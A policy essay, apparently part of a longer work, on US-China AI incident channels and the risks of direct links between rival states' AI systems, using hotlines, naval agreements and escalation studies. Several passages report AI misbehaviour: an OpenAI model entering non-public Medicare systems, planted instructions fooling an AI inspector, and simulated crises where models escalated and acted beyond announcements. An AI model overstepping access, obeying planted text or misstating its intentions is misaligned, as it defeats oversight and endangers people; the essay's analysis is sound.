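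In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to report certain events to each other, including nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Ruhl wants the United States and China to copy this agreement as well as the hotline. An agreement on AI could cover accidents, large training runs and new military systems.

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. American officials reportedly used the military link in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise attack. But China has also ignored such lines, including during the 2023 dispute over its spy balloon. Ruhl treats this as a reason to work harder on building the habit of using them, though it is also a reason to doubt that better equipment would solve the problem.

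### The incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and both governments announced the channel at the end of the visit. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

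*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China. Each describes a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

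The announcements leave out most of what an operator would need to know. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

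In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected the US government. A prompt alert could have explained the event, but only if OpenAI had told the US government, the government had considered it serious enough to report, and Beijing had believed the explanation.

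It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi there on 19 November, Trump said that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

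According to China's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI risks. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. By early December, no public report had described a separate session or any use of the channel. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or their officials may have met privately.

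The Shenzhen meeting produced a statement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account is vaguer and refers only to keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Many actions fall between a missile strike, which would presumably count as major, and a patrol boat's change of course, which presumably wouldn't.

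The two governments also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Like the hotline and the incident channel, this would connect people, and neither country's September announcement proposes a link between national AI systems. It is harder to be sure that no government has ever proposed one, because much military planning is secret.

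### What a direct link could add

Machines could pass on a warning faster than people can. The closest official plan dates from June 2000, when the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data from their missile-warning systems. Officers from both countries would have staffed the centre, but it never opened. A link between AI systems could replace those officers and save several minutes.

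Having officers review alerts before they reach a rival state would add minutes of delay, but the officers would also catch false alarms, which outnumber real ones when serious incidents are rare. Even software that made one mistake a day would raise 365 false alarms a year, against perhaps two real incidents. A rival that received every alert automatically would soon stop paying attention, or might overreact to a false one.

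Ruhl imagines a case in which minutes would matter. China needs American help at once after learning that an AI system in a third country is gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. A direct link would deliver the warning sooner, but the two governments would still have to decide what to do. They could save more time by agreeing on a plan beforehand.

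The second possible use is coordination between uncrewed ships or aircraft, whose encounters may unfold too quickly for people to phone each other. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the two navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, use recognised signals and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. They also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

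A study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the commission's idea in more detail, according to Ruhl, who manages the fund that paid for the study. Support also comes from the Chinese side, where Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, has cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the two countries' rivalry.

An incidents agreement might not require the machines to communicate, because each side could program its vessels to follow the same rules. But some of the vocabulary for direct communication already exists. In 2014, the United States, China and other Pacific countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned naval encounters that includes short standard signals.

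A third use would be checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI development. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check what a data centre had been used for. In principle, an AI inspector could examine the records inside the other country's data centre and send out only "compliant" or "not compliant". This would reveal very little, but the country under inspection would control everything the inspector read. It could plant instructions in the records to make the inspector report "compliant", and the inspecting country would have trouble telling that report from a genuine one. Sensors and sealed equipment would be less flexible than an AI inspector, but planted instructions would not work on them.

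### Forgery, spying and manipulation

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no reliable way to verify who sent a message. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Anyone relying on the AIS data could have believed that two NATO warships were provoking Russia.

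Cryptographic signatures would make this kind of forgery much harder. They wouldn't help if an attacker stole the key or took over the system that holds it, and a third country that wanted to start a fight would have good reason to try. A government can also sign a lie, such as a report that a working drone has malfunctioned.

Honest messages carry a different risk, because they reveal what the sender knows. If an American system warns a Chinese one about a submerged drone, it also reveals that American sensors can detect the drone there. China could then send drones along different routes and use the warnings to map the sensors. Reports about AI incidents could similarly reveal what a secret model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. People writing a report could leave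 out those details more easily than an agent answering questions could, particularly when American agencies already accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models.

States can also manipulate an agent more easily than ordinary criminals can. An intelligence service can study one target for years. If the target runs on a published model, the service can test thousands of attacks on its own copy before sending the target a message. The target's owner may never see a failed attempt, so the monitoring that helps firms would give much less warning.

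Speed could make any of these problems worse. Suppose two defence systems each respond within two seconds, and each response moves the dispute one step up a ten-step scale from a routine warning to an attack. The dispute would reach an attack within 20 seconds, before a duty officer had finished reading the first message. Real armed forces have barriers between those steps, but automating the responses would remove some of those barriers.

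In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. He would have had much less room for judgement if the Soviet system had been able to raise the country's alert level and an American system had automatically responded.

As a safeguard, states could let machines lower an alert automatically but allow only people to raise it. This would prevent the 20-second climb, but it would also give an attacker a reason to forge a stand-down message to the other side. It is safer to let messages trigger small precautions, such as slowing a patrol boat, but never raise or lower the readiness of a country's defences.

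Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue more broadly in their SIPRI essay that contact between AI agents is a problem for international security, and that governments need safeguards before it becomes common. They worry about harm that appears only when agents interact, which rivals would find especially hard to test for. Two trading firms can arrange a joint trial, but two armed forces would be reluctant to show each other how their systems respond under pressure.

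### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Rivera, Mukobi and others put eight language model agents in charge of one imaginary country each to see whether they would escalate conflicts. All eight agents in a simulation ran on the same model. Over 14 simulated days, they could send each other private messages and choose from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a world with no conflict at the start.

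All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They often built up arms in response to each other, even when nobody had attacked, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, now long out of date, so the study is mainly useful as an early warning.

In another 2024 study, Lamparth and others compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but with important differences, such as a tendency towards more aggressive action in some cases. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers rarely disagreed. A government that used such a model to check its own thinking might therefore hear fewer objections than it would from human advisers.

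In a more recent study, published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. This design is more relevant to a direct link because in each turn a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The other side could remember past announcements and judge whether to believe the next one.

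At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. Payne also found that conflicts sped up when both sides' threats were believable, the opposite of what supporters of deterrence would hope.

The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the stakes rose. By then, its opponents were treating its announcements as reliable. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but much more aggressive under a deadline, so a test without time pressure could have made it look safer than it was.

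These results don't predict that real systems would start a nuclear war. The models played only 21 games, with no real victims, and developers have since released more capable models. Governments also have little reason to give a language model control of nuclear weapons. The studies measured escalation, so they don't show whether the same models would have done better without a way to communicate. Still, they give fairly good reason to doubt that free conversation would calm a crisis by itself, and to treat a rival system's honesty in small matters as weak evidence of its honesty in large ones.

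### Two vessels on a collision course

Suppose two rival navies each have an uncrewed patrol vessel in a disputed strait. The vessels are two nautical miles apart and heading towards each other at 20 knots each, so they will meet in three minutes. If each needs the last minute to turn clear, they have two minutes to agree which way each will turn. The navies could not arrange this over a hotline in time.

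**No link.** The international collision rules require two vessels that meet head-on to turn right. This works without any message if both vessels interpret the situation the same way. But suppose they are slightly out of line, so that each has the other a little to its right. One vessel calculates that they will pass safely but closely, and edges left to widen the gap. The other treats the meeting as head-on and turns right. Because they are facing opposite ways, both are now moving towards the same side of the strait.

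The rules require a vessel in doubt to assume a head-on meeting, but the first vessel isn't in doubt; its software has reached a different answer. If the vessels collide, each navy will have only its own records, and each may suspect the other of ramming.

**A fixed-format link.** Ships have long used their horns to send fixed-format messages. One short blast means the ship is turning right, two mean it is turning left, and three mean its engines are running in reverse. A radio version could have three fields: one of four manoeuvres, one of 16 starting times, and whether the vessel has a fault. That allows 128 possible messages (4 × 16 × 2), so each would carry 7 bits, not counting the vessel's identity and signature.

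The first vessel announces a left turn, and the other announces a right turn. The software detects the conflict within a second. If the agreed rule gives priority to right turns, both turn right, and they still have nearly three minutes to move across and pass on the usual side. As with TCAS between aircraft, the vessels can communicate only about maneuvers.

The link also has to be safe when someone lies. If a vessel announces a right turn and then goes left, the other can see this on its radar. So each vessel should let a message make it more cautious, but should never come closer because of a message than it otherwise would. If somebody jams the link, both vessels follow the ordinary rules. Each vessel should also copy every message to the people responsible for that vessel, so that they can explain the encounter to the other government before rumours spread.

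A remaining danger is that commanders who rely on the link to prevent collisions might send their vessels closer to the other side's, which would undo some of the added safety. The navies could check for this at their annual meetings under the 1972 agreement by comparing how close their vessels had come to each other.

**Free conversation.** Suppose one vessel is towing an 800-metre sonar cable. It can't report this in the three fields, so the other vessel could avoid a collision but still run over the cable. In free text, the first vessel could tell the other about the cable.

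If the AI models on rival naval vessels could talk to each other, one might announce that a strait belongs to its country and demand to know what the other vessel is doing there. The other vessel's model could reveal its mission or agree to leave, and the first country could later present that answer as an admission about who owns the strait. The replying model could also issue a threat that no admiral had approved, or follow an instruction hidden in the first vessel's message.

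The navies could fix the cable problem by adding a field for the length of anything in tow. They would probably discover other missing fields after the first few encounters and could add those at their annual meeting. Letting the machines converse freely would avoid that wait, but it would also let them discuss sovereignty during a near miss. People on shore can discuss that later over existing lines.

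### Which arguments carry over from firms

Much of the case for narrow channels between firms also applies to states. A message with 128 possible values is easy to test no matter who sends it, and either side can close its own end. States, like wholesalers, benefit from keeping their systems separate, so that a fault in one country's missile-warning system can't cause an alarm in the other's. For systems like these, the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of a fault spreading would be hard to justify.

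Arguments that depend on legal remedies apply poorly to rival states. If a firm's agent makes an unauthorised purchase, a court can order the firm to pay for it. No court could reliably make the United States or China pay for a damaged warship, and money wouldn't undo any retaliation. A state also can't ask a judge to make its rival hand over logs, so it would have to rely on the messages it had received and its own sensor records.

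States can still punish each other by withdrawing cooperation. A navy that lies over the vessel link might gain a few hundred metres of water, but it would lose the other side's trust in every later encounter. If the vessels meet every week, that trust is usually worth more than the water. But a state that has decided to attack has little reason to protect its reputation. The link would therefore be least reliable just before a war, and states shouldn't treat silence or reassurances over the link as evidence that an attack isn't coming.

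Intermediaries are possible but harder to find, because nobody can expel a great power from the sea the way a marketplace can expel a dishonest seller. A neutral country could still pass on messages, as Switzerland has done between the United States and Iran for decades, or host joint tests of the vessels' software. Passing messages through a third country would be useful for sensitive exchanges that are not urgent, but too slow for vessels three minutes apart.

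The argument about collusion partly reverses for rival states, because most outsiders benefit when rival powers avoid a collision, whereas customers lose when competing sellers coordinate. Smaller countries might reasonably object if two large ones began using the link to settle disputes about other people's waters. Limiting the link to messages about manoeuvres would help prevent that too.

Closing a channel also means something different between states. A retailer that switches off its link for a day may annoy the box maker, but a navy that did so without warning could make its rival think an attack had begun. The two navies would need to announce every rehearsal in advance and exchange regular test messages, as the hotline's operators did, so that each could tell a broken radio from deliberate silence.
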